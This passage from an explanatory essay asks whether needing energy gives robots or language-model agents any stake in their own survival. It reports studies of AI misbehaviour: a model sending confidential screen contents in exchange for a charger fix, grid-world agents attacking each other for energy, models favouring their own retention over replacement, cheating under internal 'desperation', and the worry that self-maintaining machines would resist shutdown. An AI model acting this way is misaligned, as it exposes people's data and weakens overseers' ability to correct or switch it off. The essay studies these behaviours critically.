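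An observer could not always tell which robot was better off by watching. Lewis and Cañamero describe two idealised robots that spend the same time searching and consume the same amounts of food and drink. One drinks until its thirst is well below its hunger, while the other leaves earlier and stays closer to the fatal limit throughout. Their movements look identical, so the difference appears only in a record of their deficits.

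Lewis and Cañamero varied the pleasure signal and the arena but kept the robot's needs in place. If they had removed the needs by holding both deficits at zero, the formula would have given zero hunger and zero thirst whatever the camera detected, and the Nao would presumably have stood still in its neutral posture. Its designers had written the link between need and action into the formula, whereas evolution had to produce that link in the fuel-cell robots.

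## Language models given a draining battery

Lewis and Cañamero wrote a formula that turned the Nao's hunger and thirst into actions. A large language model has no such formula. Its developers train it to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to act as a helpful assistant. Neither stage requires it to keep a battery charged. In 2025, two groups put such models in charge of bodies that could run out of energy, one using a real robot and the other a simulated world.

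### A robot that fetches butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can operate a robot in an office. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI models in practical jobs. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a research robot with a wheeled base from iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. At each step, the model received information about the robot's surroundings, wrote out some reasoning and picked one command, such as driving half a metre, going to a point on the map, taking a photo, sending a message or docking. The model did not control the motors directly.

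In the main task, the robot had to drive to the kitchen, wait for someone to load the butter, deliver it and return to its dock, all within 15 minutes. Five shorter tasks tested parts of this job, such as working out which of several packages contained butter. Each model tried each task five times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40 percent of its attempts on average. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37 percent, GPT-5 30 percent, Gemini ER 1.5 27 percent, Grok 4 23 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 7 percent. Three people who steered the robot with the same commands averaged 95 percent. No model detected that the person waiting for the butter had left their desk. These scores are for models from 2025. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) has since tested language models on a wider range of bodies, including a real robot dog.

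The scored runs did not test how a model handles a low battery, because the researchers started each run with enough charge.

### Twenty-five failed dockings

The low battery was an accident early in the project, when Claude Sonnet 3.5 was running the robot. The charging dock malfunctioned as the battery drained, and after each failure the model received the same instruction to redock.

In its first reply, the model calmly reported that docking had timed out and that the battery was at 19 percent and not charging, and it suggested checking that the robot could detect the dock. The second reply was similar. By the 21st attempt, the model was reporting a "system meltdown". By the 23rd, it had written a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety", and on the 25th it wrote a musical about docking, to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

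The model's replies became more alarmed although the battery readings in them did not change. Every reply with readings that Sharrock and colleagues reproduce gives 19 percent, 14.11 volts and a current of −0.91 amps. At that current the robot was using about 13 watts, so its charge should have fallen unless the attempts followed each other very quickly. The later replies may have repeated old readings. Either way, the model was not responding to a falling number. The count of failures and the amount of dramatic text in the conversation did change, and language models tend to continue such text in the same style.

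The episode also doesn't show a model putting its power supply ahead of its work, because docking was the task it had been given.

Sharrock and colleagues report seeing this behaviour once, in one model, and could not recreate it in newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but wrote nothing comparable. The Tom's Guide article *Office robot fails a simple task — but nails Robin Williams impression* also reported that other models handled the low battery differently.

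The incident prompted the researchers to run a deliberate test. They let the battery run low, led the model to believe that its charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have understood that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but disclosed the laptop's location. The researchers don't describe making the same request when the battery was full, so the low charge may not have affected either response.

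### Scarcity in a grid world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells and had a language model choose each agent's actions. Moving used 2 units of simulated energy, staying put used 1, and stepping onto a food source added 50. Agents could also share energy, attack each other or use 150 units to reproduce. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy.

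The instructions gave these rules without telling the agents to survive. But they did say that agents would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others for their energy. They also asked the model to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step.

When food was plentiful, the agents behaved as if they had aims besides survival. A lone agent run by GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced when they had little more than the 150 units this required. An agent with 160 units would have had 10 left, enough for five moves. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents had an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but reproduction was also one of the few actions the agents were given.

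To test scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a second test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe route. Others had to cross a poison zone and were warned in their instructions that entering it would soon kill them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each behaviour occurred.

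| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was in a game | Shared energy | Followed the task, safe route | Followed the task, poison route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
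| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Three of the eight models attacked the other agent. There was no food, so an attack could gain at most the other agent's 20 units of energy and only postpone the attacker's removal. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away instead. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash did, although Masumori and Ikegami link aggression to larger models.

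Telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that its aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, because it fell when the danger was only a game. However, GPT-4o was responding to how the situation was described, since the added sentence didn't change the agents' energy or what happened when it reached zero.

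The samples are also small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which implies six trials per setting. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would still appear about 8 percent of the time.

The paper's headline result on the poison zone is a drop in compliance from 100 to 33 percent, which occurred in three models. GPT-4o-mini also fell to 33 percent, but from only 50 percent when the route was safe. Three other models always went ahead despite the poison.

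### What running out would have ended

A flat battery would have stopped the TurtleBot, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran on computers elsewhere and would have kept answering other people. When an agent in the grid world ran out of energy, the program stopped prompting the model for that agent's actions, and the model remained available for the next trial. People supplied the TurtleBot's dock and electricity, and the program placed the food in the grid world.

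The Khepera's controllers returned to the charger because earlier controllers that did so had left more copies. Nobody selected GPT-4o or Claude for keeping a robot charged, so if a language model writes or acts as though it has to stay alive, the cause must be something else in its training or its instructions.

### Imitation, reasoning or a tendency to persist

Masumori and Ikegami think the survival behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a model's survival language only recombines what people have written about survival and is not evidence of a self. In its tests, longer prompts increased this language in 10 of 12 models, and prompts with tighter constraints reduced it in most.

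The docking episode fits this explanation well. Claude Sonnet 3.5 borrowed a line from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a pun on Descartes and a song from a musical. Stories about malfunctioning robots are common, and 20 failed attempts to dock resemble the start of one.

Models can write similar text without being given a battery. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles, rejected every answer, and scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. With Google's Gemma 27B, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70 percent of the eight-turn runs contained strongly negative language. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, that share was below 1 percent. Repeated failure alone can therefore make some models write as if in growing distress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed almost entirely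 calm, so the tests don't establish that failure caused the similar text from Sonnet 3.5.

Soligo and colleagues traced the difference between model families to the later stage of training, which turns models into assistants. Before that stage, Gemma and two other models produced similar amounts of negative language. Afterward, Gemma produced more and the others produced less. A further round of training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut the share of Gemma's replies that were highly frustrated from 35 to 0.3 percent. Changes in training may also explain why newer Claude models did not repeat the docking episode, though nobody has tested this.

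What a model learns from human writing can affect its actions as well as its words. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation. The pattern became active when the model was running out of its allotted tokens, or units of text, during a long coding session. It also rose with each failed attempt at an impossible programming task. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm. Anthropic says these findings don't establish whether the model feels anything.

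Another explanation is that an agent must stay active to finish its task, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep going. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes cases of models resisting shutdown to this pursuit of goals rather than to a survival instinct.

This reasoning could explain some of the refusals to cross the poison. The instructions warned that death would come soon after entering, so an agent might conclude that it would never reach the treasure. The three models that always went ahead averaged 6.7 units of progress, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so they may have died partway. If so, staying out did not reduce an agent's chance of completing the task. The reasoning explains the attacks less well, because the two starving agents had no task to finish.

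*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared the effects of usefulness and alarming language more directly. Ten models were given routine computing jobs that each offered a shortcut, usually one that the rules forbade. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of runs overall. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the job could not be done any other way, but fell by half a point when the language made the situation sound existential. The jobs did not involve a draining battery, but the results show that a practical reason can matter much more than a dramatic description.

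Finally, training may have left some models with a general tendency to favour their own survival, even when it serves no task. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under survival pressure to a self-preservation trait inside the model, and reports that adjusting this trait changes the behaviour.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias by asking models whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. In 13 of 23 models, more than 40 percent of answer pairs favoured whichever system the model had been told it was. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.5 percent. But the proposed replacement is not yet in use and has no position to preserve, so a model that simply argues for its assigned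 role would score the same as one that tries to persist.

These explanations can overlap, since a tendency to persist might itself have been learned from human writing.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to changes in the test:

| Change | If the model imitates human writing | If it reasons about its task | If it tends to persist |
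|---|---|---|---|
| Call energy a "quota" and death "the end of the run" | Survival behaviour weakens | Little change | Little change |
| Guarantee that the task will be finished even if the agent is removed | Little change | Survival behaviour weakens | Little change |
| Keep the talk of hunger and death, but state that nothing happens at zero | Survival behaviour may continue | Survival behaviour stops | Survival behaviour stops |

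Masumori and Ikegami made only a small part of the first change. They replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved much as before. In every version, they kept the statement that agents without energy die.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) used neutral wording to test what models report about themselves. Some models had a tool described as "restoring equilibrium", while others had a plain status check. Neither tool helped with the task, but the models' reports still depended on how the tool was described. A similar test of the docking episode would give a robot a full battery and have it fail 25 times at a task unrelated to power.

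*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest test of language about death. Its agents share a simulated fishery and vote on laws, including laws that remove a member. Rehm kept one such law fixed and varied a short note to the voters. A note that the removed agent would leave unharmed made little difference, while a note that it would not survive reduced support for the law. The program did the same thing in both cases, so the mention of death itself had an effect. A note requiring due process reduced support even more.

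The models in Rehm's study also favoured themselves. In seven of eight, agents were less willing to vote for their own proposals when they turned out to be the one removed. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85 percent of its proposals that removed someone else and 3 percent of those that removed itself. But approval of an agent's own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent depending on one sentence of framing, which suggests that this preference is not a fixed drive to persist.

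Newer simulations in which agents need energy still lack a neutral version. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents know how much energy they have left and die at zero, and two of them repeatedly stole energy from each other. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and Galke Poech, 2026) explicitly told its agents to survive, so it cannot show whether they would try to survive without being told to.

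*The Energy Society* does make thinking itself use energy, as Toda imagined for the Fungus Eater. Generating *T* tokens with a model of size *S* costs

0.015 × *T* × √*S*

units, where *S* is roughly the number of billions of adjustable values in the model. A 1,000-token answer therefore costs 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, with 200 units for an easy one. An agent that reaches zero shuts down, but another agent can revive it with a donation.

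Hansen and colleagues told agents in some groups to maximise their own energy and agents in other groups to maximise the group's total. Agents with the shared goal began donating energy to revive others, and some gave away so much that they shut down.

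## Whether needing energy gives a robot any concern for itself

The evolved Khepera drove to its charging patch when its battery ran low, and Lewis and Cañamero's Nao looked for food and drink as its deficits rose. Both robots had self-concern in the behavioural sense, since they acted to keep themselves running. It is much harder to show that any robot has self-concern in the organisational sense, which requires a system's activity to produce and maintain the system itself.

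Enactivists, a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists who trace the mind back to the way living things maintain themselves, argue that needing energy is not enough. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps rebuilding it.
2. For this reason, some things are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them.
3. A robot that looks after its battery does not rebuild itself. Its designers settled what it is and what counts as failure.
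4. Running out of energy is therefore bad for the robot only by its designers' standards.

### Organisms rebuild themselves

The idea that an organism has to work to exist comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A stone or a parked robot continues to exist without doing anything. An organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to renew its body, and it ceases to exist if it stops. Jonas called these two cases "being by being" and "being by doing" (Guckelsberger and Salge, *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*).

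Jonas also spoke of an organism's "needful freedom". As *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) explains, an organism is free of any particular matter because it keeps its form while matter passes through it, but it always needs more. If a cell replaced a tenth of its molecules every day, only about 4 percent of the originals would be left after 30 days (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). A robot that drove to its charger every hour over the same period would still have all its original parts.

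An organism is therefore precarious. Di Paolo and Iizuka test for precariousness by imagining that one of a system's processes is isolated from the rest while the physical conditions stay the same. In a precarious system, the isolated process tends to run down.

A robot with a flat battery keeps its wheels, circuits and program, and will run again if someone charges it next week. A starved cell has no energy to pump salts across its membrane or to repair the membrane, so its contents leak out and its structure breaks down. Feeding it after that does not revive it. Bich (2024) describes living systems as made of soft components that constantly degrade, which is why they can't simply pause.

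Robots decay too, but a robot's activity mostly speeds up the decay, because driving wears out the bearings and repeated charging ages the battery. In a cell, the same activity that uses energy also carries out repairs.

Being easy to restart doesn't clearly count against a robot having any concern for itself. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) discusses seeds and spores that spend centuries frozen. Even if their metabolism stopped completely, she would not call them dead, because it could restart in suitable conditions. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who founded the theory of autopoiesis, were stricter and counted any loss of autopoiesis as death.

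If Boden is right, a robot with a flat battery has something in common with a frozen spore. But a recharged robot goes back to driving around, rather than to building its own body as a thawed spore does.

Suppose an engineer fits a robot with a fuse that burns out its processor when the battery reaches zero. Running out of energy would then destroy the robot, but it would still make none of its own parts. The enactivist argument therefore has to rest on self-production rather than on whether failure is permanent. The fact that a dead cell stays dead is a sign of self-production, but a machine can also fail permanently without producing itself.

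### Whose goal is a full battery?

Di Paolo and Iizuka list "self-recharging" among the loose meanings roboticists give "autonomous". In their stronger sense, an autonomous system follows laws that its own activity sets up. A robot that cannot regenerate its own constitution can only follow the laws in its design, however well it adapts, so its goals, including keeping its battery full, belong to the designer.

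Di Paolo and Iizuka used a simulated agent to show how hard it is to get around this problem. The agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes, and a signal controls what it does. When the signal is 0, the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, and when the signal is 1, it does the opposite. They then added a small circuit that changed the signal in response to its own rhythm and the agent's sensors. The agent now caught some circles and avoided others, and an onlooker might have called it capricious. But Di Paolo and Iizuka denied that it was setting its own goals in any strong sense, because the added circuit could just as well have been in another room, operating the agent by remote control.

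The same objection applies to a low-battery switch. An engineer could put the battery monitor in another room and have it send the recharge signal by radio, and the robot would behave the same way. Grey Walter's tortoises are a more interesting case because they had no separate monitor to move, only amplifiers that weakened as the battery ran down. But Walter chose those amplifiers, and a tortoise could not replace a burnt-out tube in them.

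Living things did not choose their goals either, though. Natural selection gave bacteria the tendency to swim toward sugar, much as artificial evolution gave the Khepera the habit of returning to the black patch. If the robot's goal cannot be its own because it came from outside, it is hard to see how the bacterium's could be.

Enactivists can answer that a system's present organisation matters more than its history. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium uses it to rebuild itself and would fall apart without it. That would be true even if the bacterium had no ancestors. Boden imagines genetic engineers creating an organism that cannot evolve, and she thinks it odd to deny that it is alive. Barandiaran and Moreno likewise propose basic metabolism as the natural origin of norms, although they think adapting to circumstances also requires a separate regulatory subsystem.

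This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. If an organism designed by people could have goals of its own, then being designed cannot be what stops a robot from having them. A dairy cow is a more familiar example. Breeders shaped its body to give milk, but its hunger still serves the cow. Di Paolo and Iizuka likewise see no contradiction in an artificial autonomous system, as long as the designer creates conditions in which the system can build itself.

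They also think that artificial evolution can help by letting a designer specify less. A designer can reward a robot for exploring indefinitely instead of telling it to head for a green light when its battery is low, and the robot may then find a source of energy that the designer hadn't anticipated. But evolution often produces simpler behaviour than the designer wanted. Tuci, Quinn and Harvey wanted a robot to learn whether a lamp stood near a hidden target or far from it. The lamp was near the target in half the trials, so evolution favoured robots that ignored the lamp, followed a fixed strategy such as always moving left, and found the target half the time. The robots learned to use the lamp only after the researchers did more design work, rewarding earlier generations for approaching it.

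### Habits as another source of goals

Some enactivists look for a source of goals that does not require a metabolism. In some of Di Paolo's work, simulated evolution selects robots for doing their task and keeping the activity of their artificial nerve cells within set limits. If the activity leaves those limits, the connections between the cells keep changing until it returns. When researchers disrupt the sensors or motors of some of these robots, the activity becomes unstable, the connections change, and the robot recovers its behaviour, even though neither it nor its ancestors had experienced that disruption.

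Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a later version with two sets of limits, one for approaching light A and one for light B. The robot tends to keep approaching one light for a while and then switch to the other. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits like this could themselves be autonomous systems.

*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) develops the idea with the example of smoking. Performing a habit strengthens the processes in the brain and body that make a person perform it again, and the habit fades if they stop. So a habit maintains itself and is precarious, even if it harms the person. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) similarly explains error as a failure of coordination among an agent's actions and goals, without appealing to evolutionary selection.

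If this is right, a robot might have a stake in its habits without needing energy. It might also have a habit that drains its battery, just as a smoker has a habit that damages the lungs. Needing energy would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for a robot to have goals of its own.

### Two design requirements

In a 2009 paper, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned the enactivist argument into two requirements for building artificial agents. The first, constitutive autonomy, is that a system must be able to generate "its own systemic identity at some level of description", as Guckelsberger and Salge quote it. The second, adaptivity, is that the system must regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving toward or away from that limit, and acts before reaching it.

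Adaptivity is much easier for a robot to achieve than constitutive autonomy. The Khepera robot set off for its charging patch sooner when it was farther away, so its behaviour depended on how close it was to running out of energy. But the experimenters had set its energy limit, and a limit imposed from outside does not give a system constitutive autonomy.

Guckelsberger and Salge argue that a robot could meet both requirements by maintaining a single quantity, its empowerment. This measures how much the robot's actions can affect what it will sense next:

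*Empowerment* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the robot's action and *S*′ is its next sensor reading. *I* is the mutual information between them, the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the robot could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the robot can tell apart.

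For example, a robot with four commands that lead to four different views has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If its battery is so weak that it can only turn its camera or stay still, its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. When the battery is flat, every command has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

A robot that protects its empowerment has to look after much more than its battery. Switching off a fully charged robot leaves its energy level high but always reduces its empowerment to zero. A lost wheel or a broken camera may also reduce its empowerment. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment kept themselves going even when energy was very scarce.

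This suggests a functional account of self-concern, in which a system needs only regulation that governs the whole of it and preserves its ability to act, and need not make its own parts. Guckelsberger and Salge go further and argue that such a system is autopoietic, because maintaining its empowerment preserves its capacity to keep doing so.

That last step is doubtful, because a robot on a mains cable could have very high empowerment without making or repairing anything. Guckelsberger and Salge themselves say that empowerment does not make a robot's existence precarious, and they assume a boundary between the robot and its surroundings without showing that the robot produces one. A functionalist could drop the claim about autopoiesis and say that regulation of the whole system is what matters, and that chemistry is just one way to achieve it. The dispute would then be about what self-concern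 means, and no experiment on the robot would settle it.

### Three senses of metabolism

Boden's paper offers a way to sort energy-dependent machines. She distinguishes three things that "metabolism" can mean.

In the weakest sense, a system metabolises if it needs energy to exist. A creature in a computer program qualifies, because cutting the computer's power destroys it. In a stronger sense, each individual has its own supply of energy, which it uses to power its behaviour, and it stops when the supply runs out. In the strongest sense, the individual also uses energy to build and maintain its body. This is what biologists normally mean by metabolism, and Boden considers it essential to life.

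Boden puts robots like Grey Walter's tortoises under the middle sense. The other machines can be sorted in the same way:

| System | Needs energy to exist | Spends its own physical supply | Builds and maintains its body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents in a grid world | Yes | No, the supply is a number | No |
| Khepera with a simulated battery | Yes | No, the supply is a number | No |
| Grey Walter's tortoises | Yes | Yes | No |
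| Cyber Rodents | Yes | Yes | No |
| EcoBot-II | Yes | Yes | No |
| EcoBot-III | Yes | Yes | No, although it fed its bacteria and removed their waste |
| The bacteria in the EcoBots | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Cyber Rodents qualify as robots, but the virtual individuals inside them do not, because those individuals shared the robot's battery and had no physical energy supply of their own.

EcoBot-III comes closer to the strongest sense than the table's "No" suggests. Boden notes that organisms convert outside energy into a common currency, such as the molecule ATP, that can power many different processes, store what they don't need immediately, and get rid of waste. The EcoBots had rough counterparts of all three. Electric charge served as the currency, EcoBot-II stored it in capacitors, and EcoBot-III expelled undigested sediment. But none of this energy went into making or repairing the machine,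 so EcoBot-III's run ended when a pump broke.

Boden defines a body as something that a living system creates and maintains through its own metabolism, so she holds that robots do not, strictly speaking, have bodies.

### Do the bacteria maintain the robot?

The bacteria in an EcoBot are alive. They use some of their food to build new membranes and proteins, and they divide. If they count as part of the robot, part of the robot has a metabolism in Boden's strongest sense. That leaves open whether they also maintain the rest of the robot or only power it.

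The bacteria in EcoBot-II only powered the robot. Their current ran its motors, thermometer and radio, none of which did anything for the bacteria, and a battery could have supplied the same power.

EcoBot-III is a harder case because the dependence went both ways. The bacteria powered the pumps, and the pumps brought the bacteria food and carried away their waste. Di Paolo and Iizuka call a system operationally closed if each of its processes depends on at least one other process in the system. The pumping would have stopped without the bacteria, and the bacteria would eventually have starved without the pumping, so both processes were also precarious. Taken literally, this definition seems to make EcoBot-III an autonomous system, but Di Paolo and Iizuka say it may need refining for systems that physically construct themselves.

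In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) argues that a loop of precarious processes is not enough, because it leaves out how an organism's structure and activity depend on each other. She draws on an account by Montévil, Moreno and Mossio that focuses on constraints. These are structures that direct a process, as a pipe directs water. A cell's membrane and enzymes are constraints. The cell uses the energy it takes in to rebuild them, and they would disintegrate if it stopped.

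EcoBot-III fails this stricter test. Its pumps and tubes carried food to the bacteria, and the bacteria supplied the energy to run the pumps, but that energy did not rebuild the pumps or the tubes.

Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that make most of their ATP, are an example of a closer partnership. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but now neither the cell nor its mitochondria can normally survive for long without the other. The ATP they make powers the cell's muscle-like movements and also the production of new proteins and membranes, including materials for the mitochondria themselves.

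The bacteria that powered the EcoBots were easy to separate from the robots. EcoBot-IV's bacteria kept producing current after the Bristol team disconnected them from the robot and used them to charge a phone. In the organisational sense, the bacteria had a stake in their food, but not in whether a robot reached its lamp or a phone made a call.

Boden discusses artificial limbs, which a person may control so well that they feel like part of the body. They are not alive in her strict sense, because metabolism does not build or maintain them. Similarly, the metabolism of an EcoBot's bacteria does not build or maintain the robot's wheels and motors, though the bacteria, unlike a person with an artificial limb, do not control these parts either.

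### Why stability is not enough

One might try to avoid these questions about parts by saying that a system has self-concern if it keeps itself in a stable condition. The most ambitious theory of this kind, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, describes organisms as keeping themselves in the states one would expect to find them in.

An unexpected state is called surprising, and the surprise of a sensory state *s* is

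−ln *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is its probability. Suppose a robot's battery is above 20 percent on 99 checks out of 100. A reading in this range has a surprise of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the rare lower reading has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A system usually cannot calculate its surprise directly because there are too many possible causes to consider. It can calculate free energy, a related quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. By keeping free energy low, the system keeps surprise low too.

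Nave objects that this reduces autonomy to a kind of stability that "pendulums and people alike" could share. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can synchronize, and the free energy principle can describe each as predicting the other's movement, even though nothing is at stake for either. Nave thinks free energy theorists must therefore either treat talk of purposes as a useful fiction or attribute purposes to almost everything.

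She also argues that stability is the wrong thing to look for in an organism. A machine stays the same machine by keeping the same parts and rules, whereas organisms depend on replacing their parts, and what they can do changes in ways nobody could list in advance.

A robot that has lain in a corner with a flat battery for a year is extremely stable, and an observer who counts how often each reading occurs will find zero charge unsurprising. To rule out a flat battery as the robot's expected state, someone has to say which states are right for the robot. Friston's followers take an organism's expected states from its body and way of life, but for a robot they would probably have to ask the designer.

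Froese, who helped write the two design requirements, defends the free energy approach with Kiverstein and Kirchhoff. They distinguish pendulums from systems that choose among sequences of actions by estimating the free energy each will lead to. Such a system balances getting what it needs against finding things out. A robot with a low battery, for instance, might drive straight to a charger it knows or first look in the next room for a closer one. A simulated bacterium has learned to swim toward food by choosing its actions this way.

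Kiverstein and colleagues discuss two technical objections. Some critics say the principle's equations describe systems that keep returning to the same states and so forget their history, while animals change permanently, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly. Others say the equations apply only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent actively controls the relationship. Kiverstein and colleagues think models of systems that never quite settle down could answer the first objection, but they say researchers still have to build those models.

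Their defence distinguishes planners from pendulums, but not organisms from robots that plan their recharging. They do not claim that free energy is enough to make the second distinction. They say the approach needs enactive theory to explain where meaning comes from, and they offer the approach as a mathematical tool for that theory. They also note that in most existing models the designer decides beforehand which actions the agent can consider.

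### Proposals to give machines real needs

If current robots have nothing at stake, engineers could try to build machines that do. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building such machines from soft, sensitive materials and having them regulate their own internal condition, as living bodies do. They predicted that these machines would have an equivalent of feelings, which would help them judge their own behaviour. The paper set out a research programme and did not report a working machine.

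Damasio also co-wrote a more detailed proposal, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). It calls for artificial agents that are vulnerable, so that the world can damage their sensors, motors and controllers, and mortal, so that some states allow no recovery. In ordinary reinforcement learning, "death" usually resets the program for another attempt, but these agents could not count on a reset.

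Christov-Moore and colleagues' first main prediction is that vulnerable agents will cope better with unfamiliar situations, because to keep their options open they have to learn what causes what. Their second is that such agents may come to care for others. An agent that depends on its neighbours has a reason to keep them in working order, and may eventually treat them as extensions of itself.

They cite several simulations in support. In some, agents that used their internal state to choose their behaviour did better than agents that did not, especially in complex surroundings. In others, agents that tried to keep as many future paths open as possible went straight for food when their energy was low and explored at other times. One such agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that a simulated pet could move more.

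In two experiments, vulnerability did not produce care until a designer connected the two agents. The agent with a pet helped it only when the researchers included the pet's state in what the agent was trying to keep open. In the other experiment, which Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, two agents both had to maintain themselves to survive. An agent that could see its partner's condition did not help until the researchers made the partner's needs part of its own drive. The simulated Cyber Rodents also had needs, and some of them evolved to exploit the others.

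These simulations also use only simulated energy, so they can test behaviour but not whether anything is at stake in the organisational sense. Christov-Moore and colleagues also define positive and negative feelings by changes in how well the agent expects to keep going. If its estimated chance of lasting another day falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the change is bad. A program can easily calculate that difference, but doing so does not show that it feels anything.

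*AGI Needs Hunger* makes the strongest claim, that artificial general intelligence will need an "artificial hunger" to have real agency, direct its own learning and be conscious. It promises predictions that future systems could prove wrong. Its main support is that all biological intelligence developed under a scarcity of energy, but this shows only that hunger was part of one route to intelligence, and the dispute is over whether another exists. The claims about agency, learning and consciousness also need separate tests, because an AI system might direct its own learning without being conscious, or be conscious without directing its own learning.

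*Energentic Intelligence* (2025) proposes agents that aim to persist instead of completing tasks. *Metabolic Self-Organization* gives Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, a finite energy budget that it uses up as it writes. Its hypothesis is that vulnerability can give rise to agency. In Boden's terms, however, the budget is only a simulated store, and the model's files remain intact when the budget reaches zero.

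The clearest risk is that a machine with a strong drive to keep running might try to stop people from turning it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Guckelsberger and Salge say it follows directly from their theory, because being switched off reduces a robot's empowerment to zero. Behavioural self-concern is enough to make a robot resist, even if it has nothing at stake.

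Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world might be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. They also expect machines to be cautious about drastic actions once they have learned how hard some damage is to undo. These hopes are reasonable, but none of the simulations they cite tested whether a vulnerable agent lets people shut it down. For an agent that acts to keep its options open, a shutdown is the kind of irreversible event it has learned to avoid.

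### Robots that take parts from other robots

In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University worked on a way for machines to renew their bodies, which they called "robot metabolism". Their robots consist of bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at the ends. A robot can grow or repair itself by attaching bars that it finds or takes from other robots.

This robot takes in matter that becomes part of its body, so it comes closer to Boden's strongest sense of metabolism than the EcoBots did. In principle, it could replace its bars one by one until none of the originals remained. It would then have something like the freedom Jonas saw in organisms, which do not depend on any particular matter to continue existing.

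But the bars are ready-made, whereas organisms, as Boden points out, have to synthesise the molecules that make up their bodies. An animal that eats meat breaks the protein down and builds its own proteins from the pieces. A robot that takes a bar from another robot is more like an animal that could replace an injured leg with one from a carcass.

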